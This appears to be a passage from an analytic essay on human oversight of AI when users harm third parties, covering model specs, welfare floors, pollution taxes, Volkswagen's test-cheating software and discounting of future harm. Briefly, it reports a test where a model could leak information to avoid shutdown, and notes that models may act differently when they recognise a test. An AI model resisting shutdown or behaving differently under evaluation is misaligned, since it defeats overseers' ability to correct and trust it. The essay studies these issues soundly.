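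A model that followed this guidance would probably not propose a coating that poisoned the village. It is harder to predict whether it would propose a legal coating that gave a few people a rash, because Anthropic asks Claude to take care with requests that are legal but moderately harmful to others, and also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

OpenAI leaves more to the user. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains OpenAI's equivalent document, which aims in part to prevent its models from causing serious harm "to users or others". The models should refuse to help make a bomb, for example. But OpenAI does not want them to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. In its example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking the user to justify the business ethically.

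OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five values, including minimizing harm and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and disclosing side effects is now a "user-level" principle. In its March post, OpenAI says that users can override defaults at that level with an explicit instruction. A manager who does not care about the village might give one, though she could not override the firm safety rules.

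In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The runoff could easily be such a case.

The main objection to limits like these is that a private company ends up deciding moral questions for its users. OpenAI writes that if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The people whom the limits protect also have little power to keep them in place. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that Claude's constitution is in practice a training tool, not a source of legal liability, so the villagers could not sue if Anthropic weakened the passage about third parties.

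Users can also switch to a different AI system. In one of the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people preferred agents with a record of dishonesty, and a manager who wants the cheapest coating could prefer an AI system without limits. Korinek and Balwit propose that society impose some norms directly on AI systems. They add that this can make wrongdoing easier to catch, because checking a lending algorithm for bias is easier than checking the decisions of many loan officers.

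The evidence that written principles change a model's behaviour is encouraging but narrow. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had an AI model write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Claude's constitution, then trained small add-ons for other models on this text. They subtracted the effect of similar training on a handbook about careful work that contained no values. In one test, a model with simulated access to email could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The add-ons almost completely stopped the leaks, but they also made the main test model refuse harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often. All the models were small, and none of the tests involved a legal product that slowly harms people elsewhere.

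### Changing who selects

The villagers could take part in the choice. Suppose coating A costs the factory $400,000 and does $300,000 of harm to the village, while coating B costs $500,000 and does $50,000 of harm. The manager prefers A because it is $100,000 cheaper, but B is better overall because it does $250,000 less harm.

Giving each affected person a vote may not lead to B. If 900 people who own or work at the factory share the $100,000 saving, each gains about $111. If 100 villagers share the extra harm, each loses $2,500. A wins by 900 votes to 100, because voting measures how many people prefer an option, not how much it matters to them.

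A veto for the village would protect it better. The villagers would accept A only if the factory paid them at least $250,000, but A saves the factory only $100,000, so the manager would have to choose B. If A saved $300,000, she could compensate the villagers in full and still keep $50,000. But if every villager held a separate veto, the last one to sign could demand most of that $50,000, and the deal might collapse.

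Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse the same problem for AI models that serve people who disagree. In their framework, each person assigns a value to every feature of an AI system's answers. The *impact* of a model is a list of numbers that shows how far its choices move each feature, on average, compared with choosing at random. Person *n*'s welfare is then

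*U*ₙ = *θ*ₙ · *ψ*

where *θ*ₙ lists the values the person places on the features and *ψ* is the model's impact. To calculate it, we multiply each value by the matching impact and add up the results. As an invented example, suppose a model's impact is +2 on cheapness and −1 on clean water. A manager who values cheapness at 1 and water at 0 gets a welfare of 2. A villager who values cheapness at 0 and water at 3 gets −3.

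Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, ordinary training on pooled human ratings has the same effect as a lottery that picks one rater at random for each question and gives the answer that person would have picked. People who are not among the raters have no influence, so a designer who trains only on the manager's ratings has already decided to give the villagers no say.

Their remedy is a *welfare floor*, a minimum below which nobody's welfare may fall. The designer maximizes total welfare subject to these floors, which is mathematically equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below them. If the villager's floor is 0, the model can no longer harm clean water, however much the manager gains.

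In a test on data from 2,387 people who had compared AI responses, maximizing total welfare, ordinary training and a lottery among the raters all left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Floors on each person's welfare removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. These results are calculations of what each model would do for people with the estimated preferences, and nobody deployed the models.

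People could also exaggerate to get a higher floor or more weight. A villager who claims to value clean water at 30 instead of 3 would pull the model towards her. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that holding a separate vote on each question removes the incentive to lie, because only the direction of each preference counts. But ignoring intensity brings back the problem with the 900 votes. In the worst case, a lottery among the raters follows the weak preferences of a large majority over the intense preferences of a few, and there is no limit to how much total welfare it can lose compared with the best choice. That pattern did not appear in the paper's four datasets, but it fits the case of a factory upstream of a village.

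The simple model of the coatings shows how much depends on who chooses:

| Who chooses | Cheapness | Villagers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, from all 100 coatings | +2.51 | −1.25 |
| The manager, after the AI system withholds the worse half | +1.64 | +0.46 |
| The manager and the villagers, with equal weight on both attributes | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| The villagers alone | −1.25 | +2.51 |

If the villagers choose alone, they treat the factory as badly as the manager treated them. Somebody has to decide how much say each side gets. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the weights and floors concentrates power in whoever does it, and they leave open who that should be. A vote also cannot represent people who cannot take part, such as those not yet born. Adding a human overseer would not help the villagers if the overseer were the manager.

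### Changing what the selector pays

The manager ignores the runoff partly because it costs her nothing. She already cares about money, so a tax, a fine or a duty to pay damages gives the runoff weight in her choice without making her care about the villagers.

| | Coating A | Coating B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | $400,000 | $500,000 | A |
| Price plus a tax equal to the harm | $700,000 | $550,000 | B |
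| Price plus expected damages, with a one in four chance of having to pay | $475,000 | $512,500 | A |
| Price plus a tax, if the government puts A's harm at only $120,000 | $520,000 | $550,000 | A |

Proposal A saves the selector $100,000 but does $250,000 more harm than proposal B, so she switches to B only if she expects to pay for more than 40% of the extra harm. If courts would catch her one time in four, they would have to award about four times the harm for her expected payment to equal it. A company without that much money could go bankrupt and leave the villagers with little compensation.

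Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans when an activity is partly worthwhile. For example, if B cost $800,000, the total cost to everyone would be $850,000 for B and $700,000 for A. A manager who paid the tax would be right to keep A, and the government could give the $300,000 in tax to the villagers. Without that payment, the tax would still lead to the choice with the lower total cost, but the village would be no better off.

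Sweden, for example, has charged large boilers since 1992 for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. It returns the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produce, so cleaner plants gain at the expense of dirtier ones. Emissions per unit of energy fell by roughly 40% in the first decade. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously or pay according to a high assumed figure, and measuring helped operators find cheap ways to burn fuel more cleanly.

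Charges work much less well when the polluter controls the measurements. Shapira and Zingales argue that polluting was profitable for DuPont at reasonable estimates of the chance of getting caught. They say legal liability, regulation and concern for reputation all failed to stop it partly because the company controlled most of the information about the harm.

A price can also weaken the concern people already have. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. A manager who felt slightly guilty about the village might similarly stop worrying once she paid a small runoff tax.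 A tax that covered the full harm would still lead her to choose B.

### Changing what the selector values

If the manager came to care about the villagers, nobody would have to police her. Philosophers have tested whether teaching can make people care about third parties, using animals as the third parties.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion, with an optional video. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the lesson.

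| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat, after | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical | 43% | 29% |

The students who studied meat bought it about one-seventh less often. This is a large effect for such a short lesson, and the receipts are better evidence than the students' own accounts of what they ate. But the students still made most of their usual meat purchases. The researchers also followed them for only weeks and had receipts for only about a third of them.

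It is also unclear whether the lesson changed what the students valued, because the researchers could not tell which part of the teaching had the effect. Some students may have learned for the first time how factory farms treat animals, in which case the suffering had been an unperceived attribute. Others may have already known and come to see it as their concern. Separating these explanations would require a third group that received only the facts.

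The students could also buy a meatless lunch at about the same price, whereas the manager would have to give up $100,000. Teaching would probably influence her less, and somebody would have to persuade her to attend. A school or employer that tries to change people's values also has to decide which values they should have, which raises the same moral worry as AI developers deciding for their users.

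### Who measures the harm?

Three of these remedies work only if someone other than the manager knows about the harm. The AI system has to predict which coatings are worse for the village before it can withhold them. The villagers need to know what each coating will do to them before they vote or use a veto, and a government has to measure the harm before it can tax it. Korinek and Balwit therefore say that judging social alignment requires first knowing a system's impacts, and they propose AI impact assessments modelled on those for roads and pipelines.

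Changing the manager's values is the only remedy that doesn't need a second observer, and that is true only for harms she can already see, such as the runoff. She can't see the sixty-year residue, so preventing that harm would still require a second observer.

Whoever enforces a limit is therefore a selector too. A regulator chooses which submitted products to approve, and it can also miss an attribute or give it no weight. Volkswagen's diesel cars show both problems.

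### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, but a driver breathes very little of his own car's exhaust, so most buyers had little personal reason to care how much a car emitted. They cared about price, power and fuel use. Volkswagen deceived some buyers who did care about pollution by advertising its American diesels as "clean". A truthful label would probably have changed little for the rest.

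The United States limited how much nitrogen oxide a new car could emit rather than relying on buyers. Regulators checked compliance by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the limits and would also sell well, so they wrote software that recognized the test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls up fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

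The regulators cared about nitrogen oxides and had the power to keep the cars off the market, but they could not see how much the cars emitted on the road. The law already allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars with two-litre engines. These penalties did not deter the company, presumably because it expected the software to keep the emissions hidden.

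Engineers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions without looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid them to measure diesel emissions on real roads, which they did by putting portable equipment in three cars. In 2014, they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it.

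Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained why, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. It had already agreed to spend up to $10 billion on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners.

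| Who was choosing | What went wrong | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Most gave nitrogen oxides little weight, and some believed the "clean" advertisements | Money for returning or repairing their cars |
| American regulators | They could not see what the cars emitted on the road | Tests on real roads by people whom Volkswagen did not control |
| Volkswagen | It knew about the pollution and put sales first | The refusal to approve new models, and then the penalties |

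The road tests would have achieved little if regulators had not been able to punish the company, and the penalties already in the law achieved nothing until somebody tested the cars on a road. The payments gave buyers a reason to bring their cars in even if they did not care about nitrogen oxides.

There is a similar problem with the limits that developers build into AI systems. Lowet and Kurzeja caution that a model may recognize when it is being tested, so good test results may not show how it will behave in use. A regulator that relied on a fixed set of test questions would have the same problem as one that tested car emissions only on rollers and to a fixed schedule. After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would also test cars in ways they could not predict.

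European regulators had evidence much earlier, because the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had also put portable equipment in diesel cars. It reported in 2011 that the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed. The Commission began work on a road test that year, but the test did not become compulsory for new models until September 2017. National authorities were responsible for approving cars and enforcing the ban on cheating software, and some were in countries where carmakers were major employers. A European Parliament inquiry blamed both the Commission and the national governments for failing to act. They already had the kind of measurement the Americans had lacked, so a better instrument would not have been enough.

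## What can be done for future people, who can neither choose nor object?

Many harms to people in the distant future, like the factory manager's sixty-year residue, combine both problems. They are hard to foresee, and the people who will suffer them cannot vote, sue, bargain or answer a survey.

The villagers could fight the runoff by refusing to sign an agreement or by going to court. If people who do not exist yet had a veto, someone living would have to use it for them. A court could award them damages in sixty years, but by then the manager will probably be dead and the company may be gone, so that gives her little reason to choose differently. Welfare floors need an estimate of what each person values, and for future people that would be a guess.

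A tax, or a limit built into the AI system, does not require the victims to act. But living people have to introduce it, pay for it and keep it in place, and they gain little from it. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* describes the underlying imbalance, in which earlier generations decide alone and later ones can neither take part nor hold them to account.

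### Unpredicted, doubtful or discounted

A harm sixty years away may get little weight because nobody predicts it, because people doubt the prediction, or because they *discount* it, meaning that they count a harm for less the later it happens. If *H* is the size of the harm, *p* the probability the manager gives it, *d* her yearly discount rate and *t* the number of years until it happens, its weight in her decision is

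*H* × *p* ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ

Suppose the residue will do 1,000 units of harm, and a cleaner coating would cost the manager the equivalent of 500 units. The table shows three versions of the manager. Each gives harm to strangers the same weight as harm to herself if it happens today.

| Why the residue gets little weight | Weight now | Weight after a test proves that the harm will happen |
|---|---|---|
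| Nobody predicts it | 0 | 1,000 |
| She gives it a 17% chance and does not discount | 170 | 1,000 |
| She is certain of it and discounts at 3% a year | 170 | 170 |

At first, all three versions keep the harmful coating. After the test, the one who had no prediction and the one who doubted it switch to the cleaner coating, but the one who discounts does not. Better evidence changes her choice when she doubts the harm, just as it does when she cannot see it, whereas discounting lowers the value she gives the harm. The reasons can also combine, so that a 17% chance discounted at 3% gives a weight of only 29.

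Doubt can be justified. If the chance really is 17%, then 170 is the correct average harm, and a manager who spent 500 units to avoid it would be spending too much. But she makes a mistake if she treats a doubtful harm as no harm at all.

The weight of a certain harm depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly discount rate | Weight of 1,000 units of harm in sixty years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 550 |
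| 3% | 170 |
| 5% | 54 |

An AI system's ranking can conceal this choice. If the system ranks 200 coatings by a total cost that discounts future harm at 5% a year, the residue adds 54 units to the total, and the manager may not know that anyone chose a rate. Even a manager who rejects discounting would then overlook most of a harm she cares about. She could avoid this by asking for the harm's size, date and probability as separate figures.

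### Should anyone discount welfare itself?

Discounting money is much less controversial than discounting welfare. If the manager put $170 in a fund that earned 3% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $1,000 in sixty years, enough to pay for $1,000 of damage. Future people may also be richer, so an extra dollar would help them less. But the fund helps the victims only if somebody sets it up and pays them, and money may not make up for an illness. If the 1,000 units already measure how much worse people's lives go, adjusting them for wealth would count the effect of wealth twice.

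The main argument against discounting future welfare is that suffering does not seem to matter less just because it happens later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would today. He also pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Few people would accept a similar discount for each mile between themselves and a victim.

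The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Arthur Pigou had already blamed discounting on a defect in how people see the future. If they were right, people discount future harm partly because they fail to perceive it, and a vivid account of life near the tanks in sixty years might change their minds. But someone can imagine the harm clearly and still think she owes less to people she will never meet.

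One argument for discounting is that humanity may not survive to suffer the harm. The British government's *Stern Review* (2006) used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason, which reduces 1,000 units to about 942 over sixty years. This adjusts for uncertainty about survival and does not support a rate of 3%.

Another argument against a zero rate is that it demands too much of the living. Suppose giving up one unit of welfare today would bring 0.01 units to each of the next 1,000 generations, or ten units in total. Under a zero rate, the living should make this sacrifice and further ones like it until they have very little left. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who proved the theorem about voting rules, concluded that each generation may give itself some extra weight. Parfit replied that we should instead limit how much a generation must sacrifice, because discounting also permits harms that a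 small sacrifice would prevent. At 5%, for example, the manager may do 1,000 units of harm to save herself 55.

People also feel closer to their children than to their distant descendants. That may justify leaving more money to the children, but it is a poor excuse for poisoning strangers. Some economists argue that governments should use the discount rates people reveal in markets, because any other rate imposes experts' values on the public. But market rates come from living people's choices about their own money over time, so they cannot show what the people who will live with the residue would accept.

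I find the case against discounting welfare stronger, at least when the harm is serious and easy to avoid. Many economists seem to agree that the rate should be low. In a survey of about 200 experts that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the most common answer for the rate on welfare itself was zero, and the median was 0.5%.

A manager who thinks discount rates of 0% and 5% are equally likely to be right can average the weights they produce, 1,000 and 54, instead of the rates themselves. The average weight, 527, corresponds to a rate of about 1.1%. This is well below the 2.5% midpoint because the weight at 5% is so small that it adds little to the average. Martin Weitzman made a similar argument in 1998 about uncertain future interest rates.

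### A vote that protects the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues built a game in which the amount one group takes determines whether the next group gets anything. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for a new group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of having a successor, so a game lasts for five groups on average.

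In 20 games, each person decided alone how much to take. Most people (68%) took a fair share of 10 units or fewer. Even so, of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only 4 still had a pool for that group. Two had a pool for the third group, and none had one for the fourth.

In another 20 games, the group voted on how much each member should take, and everyone received the median of the five votes. In all 20, the pool lasted until the game ended.

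We can see how much of this comes from the voting rule by assuming each person independently wants 10 units with a probability of 68% and 20 units otherwise. When people decide alone, one person taking 20 pushes the total to at least 60, so the pool survives only if all five take 10, which has a probability of 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With a vote, only three of the five need to want 10, and the probability is about 81%. People also became more restrained when they voted, with 88% choosing 10 or fewer, which would raise the probability to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the vote reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared others would not.

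Everyone knew the rules, so ignorance of the harm cannot explain much of the damage. Most people valued the next group's welfare enough to give up half of what they could have taken. The rest seem indifferent, though some may have expected somebody else to empty the pool anyway, in which case taking less would have lost them 10 units and helped nobody.

The vote gave later groups no say and no new information. It protected them because a majority of the living already cared about them, and a group with three selfish members would have voted to empty the pool. The vote also had to bind everyone. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five members ignore it, the pools did much worse. In simulations based on these choices, 1.5% of pools survived for 15 groups, against 84% when the vote bound all five members. A coating manufacturer that gives up a harmful product while its competitors keep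 selling theirs may likewise achieve little.

### One person speaks for later groups

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested what happens when somebody argues on behalf of those who come later. They put 180 students at a Japanese university into 12 chains of five three-person groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two amounts of money and divide the chosen amount among its members. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which cut both amounts by 900 yen for every later group, or 2,700 yen, which left them unchanged. Later groups faced the same kind of choice with whatever amounts remained. A chain that always took the larger amount would earn 9,000 yen in total, while one that always took the smaller would earn 13,500.

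In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Their pay depended on what their own group took, so the role gave them no financial reason to argue for the future. Kamijo and colleagues also used a questionnaire to identify *prosocial* people, who tend to choose outcomes that are equal or good for everyone.

| Who chose the smaller, sustainable amount | Without a spokesperson | With a spokesperson |
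|---|---|---|
| All groups | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Groups with three prosocial members | 7 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| Groups with fewer prosocial members | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |
| Individual members, leaving out the spokespeople | 28% | 54% |

All the participants had seen a chart of the payments for every possible sequence of choices, so the spokesperson did not supply missing facts. But people can know something without thinking about it when they choose, as the shoppers did with sales tax. The change in the other members suggests that the role made them give later groups more weight, though the spokesperson may only have reminded them of those groups. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving some groups a written reminder of what later groups would lose, and no spokesperson.

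The students may also have done what they thought their professors wanted, as Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge. Participants could see the next groups in the waiting room, but nobody can see the people who will live sixty years from now. Because each group knew what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, the 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be.

Later studies have mixed results. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, used a version with one person per generation. Before choosing, some players imagined being the next person in line and made a request to themselves from that position. These players were 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably, according to Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*.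 In Kuo and colleagues' online survey in Taiwan, imagining future generations raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, though nobody who chose the tax had to pay it. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in Bangladesh that found an effect in the countryside but little in the city, and another in which imagining future people did not make participants more willing to donate to environmental groups.

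People's concern also depends on who the future people are. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments using the same type of game, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People chose more sustainably when the benefit would go to future members of their own group, and more selfishly when it would go to outsiders. This held for groups the experimenters made up and for Japan and China. A discount rate cannot explain this difference, because it depends only on when a harm happens. A spokesperson for "future generations" may therefore do more for the selector's own descendants than for people downstream in another country.

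### A commissioner for future generations

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gave the spokesperson's role to a public official, the Future Generations Commissioner, whose duty is to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The Act also requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to take account of the long term, but it does not cover private factories.

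The commissioner can give advice, carry out research and publish recommendations. The strongest power is to review a public body, which must hand over relevant information unless the law forbids it. The body must then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to or decides to do something else. It must publish its response, including the reasons for any refusal. Most of these powers help a public body see long-term effects, but a body that sees them and does not care can still refuse to follow the recommendations.

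The Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), concluded that progress over the Act's first ten years was mixed and that system-wide change had still not been achieved. Only the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had used the power of review, and only twice. She told the committee that reviews are expensive, but that the threat of one had sometimes been enough. The economist Calvin Jones said in evidence that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, which is about five pence for every £1,000. The Welsh Government both appoints the commissioner and funds the office.

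The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. Howe and several others who had shaped or monitored the Act preferred to keep emphasizing encouragement. A commissioner for future generations depends on the support of current voters. Israel once had one who could delay legislation, and two researchers told the committee that this power led to the abolition of the post after one term.

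It is hard to show what the Act has changed. Emily Price's *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* describes the best-known possible example. In 2019, the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have crossed the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels, although a public inquiry had found the road to be in the public interest. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, says the Act helped to stop it. But the cost had also risen to more than £1.6 billion, and the government might have cancelled the road even without the Act.

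Favourable opinions of the office are even weaker evidence. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that 86% of stakeholders in the commissioner's own survey had a positive impression of it, while the Senedd committee found that public awareness of the Act was low. The commissioner's powers are also limited. Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that Walker wants Wales to stop approving AI data centres until there is national guidance on their use of energy and water. The Act gives him no power to impose this pause.

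### Would the residue harm anyone?

Parfit raised a different difficulty, the *non-identity problem*, in *Reasons and Persons*. Each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a month later, someone else would have been born. Large decisions affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after enough time, a different decision would have produced an entirely different population.

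Suppose the harmful coating is cheap enough for the factory to expand, and new workers move to the area and start families. Sixty years later, 100 of their descendants live near the tanks. The residue makes them ill, but their lives are still well worth living, with a welfare of 80 each. With the cleaner coating, the factory would not have expanded, and 100 other people would have lived there with a welfare of 90 each.

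It seems obvious that the manager should choose the cleaner coating. But we usually say that a choice harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If she chooses the other coating, the 100 people who fall ill would not have existed had she chosen the cleaner one, so by this definition she has not harmed them.

Parfit did not conclude that such choices are acceptable. He proposed that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome in which people have better lives is better, whoever those people are. In the example, the cleaner coating is better because it leads to 9,000 units of welfare rather than 8,000. This principle does not apply when the numbers differ, and the obvious ways to extend it have problems. Adding up everyone's welfare, for example, can rank a huge population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives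 are excellent. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion* and never found a theory that fully satisfied him.

Other philosophers change the definition of harm. Elizabeth Harman argues that causing somebody to be ill or in pain harms them even if they would not otherwise have existed. The manager would then have harmed all 100 people. But parents also cause their children to exist in a world where they will sometimes be ill, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why having a child is usually acceptable. One possible explanation is that parents cannot have a child without these risks, while the manager could have chosen a coating without the residue. David Boonin accepts Parfit's argument and concludes that such choices need not be wrong, however strange that seems.

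The problem does not apply to everyone the residue affects. A ten-year-old who lives in the village today will be seventy when the residue does its damage. She exists whichever coating the manager picks, so the residue would harm her in the ordinary sense. The choice also takes time to affect who is born, and replacing one can of paint with another will change far fewer lives than building a motorway.

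The Welsh Act largely avoids the problem because it protects the ability of future generations to meet their needs, whoever belongs to them. The spokespeople in Kamijo and colleagues' experiment also argued for whichever students came next. Liability is more vulnerable to the problem, because courts usually set compensation by comparing the victim's position with what it would have been without the wrongful act. Most American states, for example, reject claims by people born with a disability who argue that a doctor's mistake led to their birth.

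Parfit's argument also affects the disclosure test. Suppose the manager sees an accurate forecast of the residue, believes it and does not discount it, but keeps the coating because she objects only to making particular people worse off. The test would class the residue as something she does not care about, although she might refuse to hurt anybody who already exists. Testing the soil for longer would not change her mind. Somebody would have to persuade her that it matters how well people's lives go, even when her choice decides which people will live.

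## Why do arguments about human oversight confuse the two?

Most people who write about human oversight of AI assume that the selector wants good things and makes mistakes only when she fails to see something. Under that assumption, showing her the proposals clearly seems enough to make the system safe. It isn't enough for someone like the factory manager, who reads about the runoff and picks the coating anyway. Words such as "the user", "we" and "humans" make this problem easy to miss, because they can mean the person who chooses, the people who live with the result, or both.

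### An AI system that only suggests plans

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donating to the institute. This small research group expected somebody to eventually build AI far more intelligent than people, and wanted to work out how to give it a "Friendly" goal, one in reasonable harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky argued that a safer design already existed.

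His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If he dislikes the route "for whatever reason", he can change the settings or ignore it. He called such a program a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and other actions that would score well. The user of a tool is therefore a selector who chooses from a pool of proposals.

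This design relies on the user's dislike of bad plans to protect people. Suppose a driver who is late for a meeting asks for the fastest route, and the map sends her down a narrow street past a primary school just as the children are leaving. The map shows the school and the time, and she takes the route because it saves four minutes. The program has not misled her and she was free to refuse, but her approval made the children no safer than if the car had driven itself.

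Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied that the user would often be unable to judge the plan. A program cannot examine every possible plan for a hard problem, so it takes shortcuts and offers a good one it happened to find. The program's reasons may be useless to a person. If you asked the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full explanation would be a search through an enormous number of positions. If a more advanced system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold into the right shape.

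Yudkowsky also did not think that programmers could solve this by telling the system to leave users with accurate beliefs. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that they will certainly die soon, so it tells them this. The patient's suicide makes the statement true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

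In both medical examples, the person at risk is the one the system is supposed to help. In the formula *b* = *a* × *v*, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about *a*, how well the user can perceive what is wrong with a plan, and neither questions *v*. Researchers have since improved *a* with programs such as AlphaFold, which predict the shapes of most proteins well. Yudkowsky's protein would therefore be easier to check today, but progress of that kind would not help the children outside the school.

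Karnofsky makes the substitution when he compares the two designs. The Institute's agent was supposed to have a goal that suited humanity, whereas his tool has to offer plans that its user does not reject. He concludes that the tool is much safer. He may well be right about the risk of an AI system pursuing a goal of its own, but concluding that the tool is safer for everybody also requires assuming that the user would reject plans that harm other people.

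Karnofsky had noticed this a year earlier. In emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, discussed a program that only predicts the results of possible actions. Karnofsky wrote that it would be enormously dangerous, because it would "help its user get whatever that user wanted". He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about it ending up serving some strange goal. Tallinn agreed that someone could use it that way. He added that somebody could also connect a simple second program that kept asking the predictor what to do next and acted on the answers, for example to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

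The 2012 post also calls tools dangerous, but the greedy person it describes is a programmer who launches an agent to gain power. Yudkowsky's reply focuses on whether people could understand a tool's plans, so the exchange largely left out users with bad or careless wishes.

### An AI system that does what its operator wants

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, gave a widely used definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying his best to do what his employer wants. If the assistant buys her apples because he thinks she likes them, he is aligned even if she prefers oranges, because alignment describes his motives and not his knowledge.

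Christiano deliberately left the operator's values out of this definition. He wants AI systems to try to do the right thing, and he treats "figuring out which thing is right" as a separate problem. But doing what the operator wants is the same as doing the right thing only if the operator wants the right thing. An assistant who finds the manager the cheapest legal coating and describes the runoff on the first page of the report is fully aligned with her by this definition.

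Christiano's wording elsewhere shows how easily the two merge. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he first describes an aligned system as one that does what "you" want, then what "we" want, and then contrasts it with a system that works against humanity. In *AI alignment topics*, he defines alignment more broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". The runoff is against some people's interests, so a system that served the manager perfectly could fail this definition while meeting the 2018 one.

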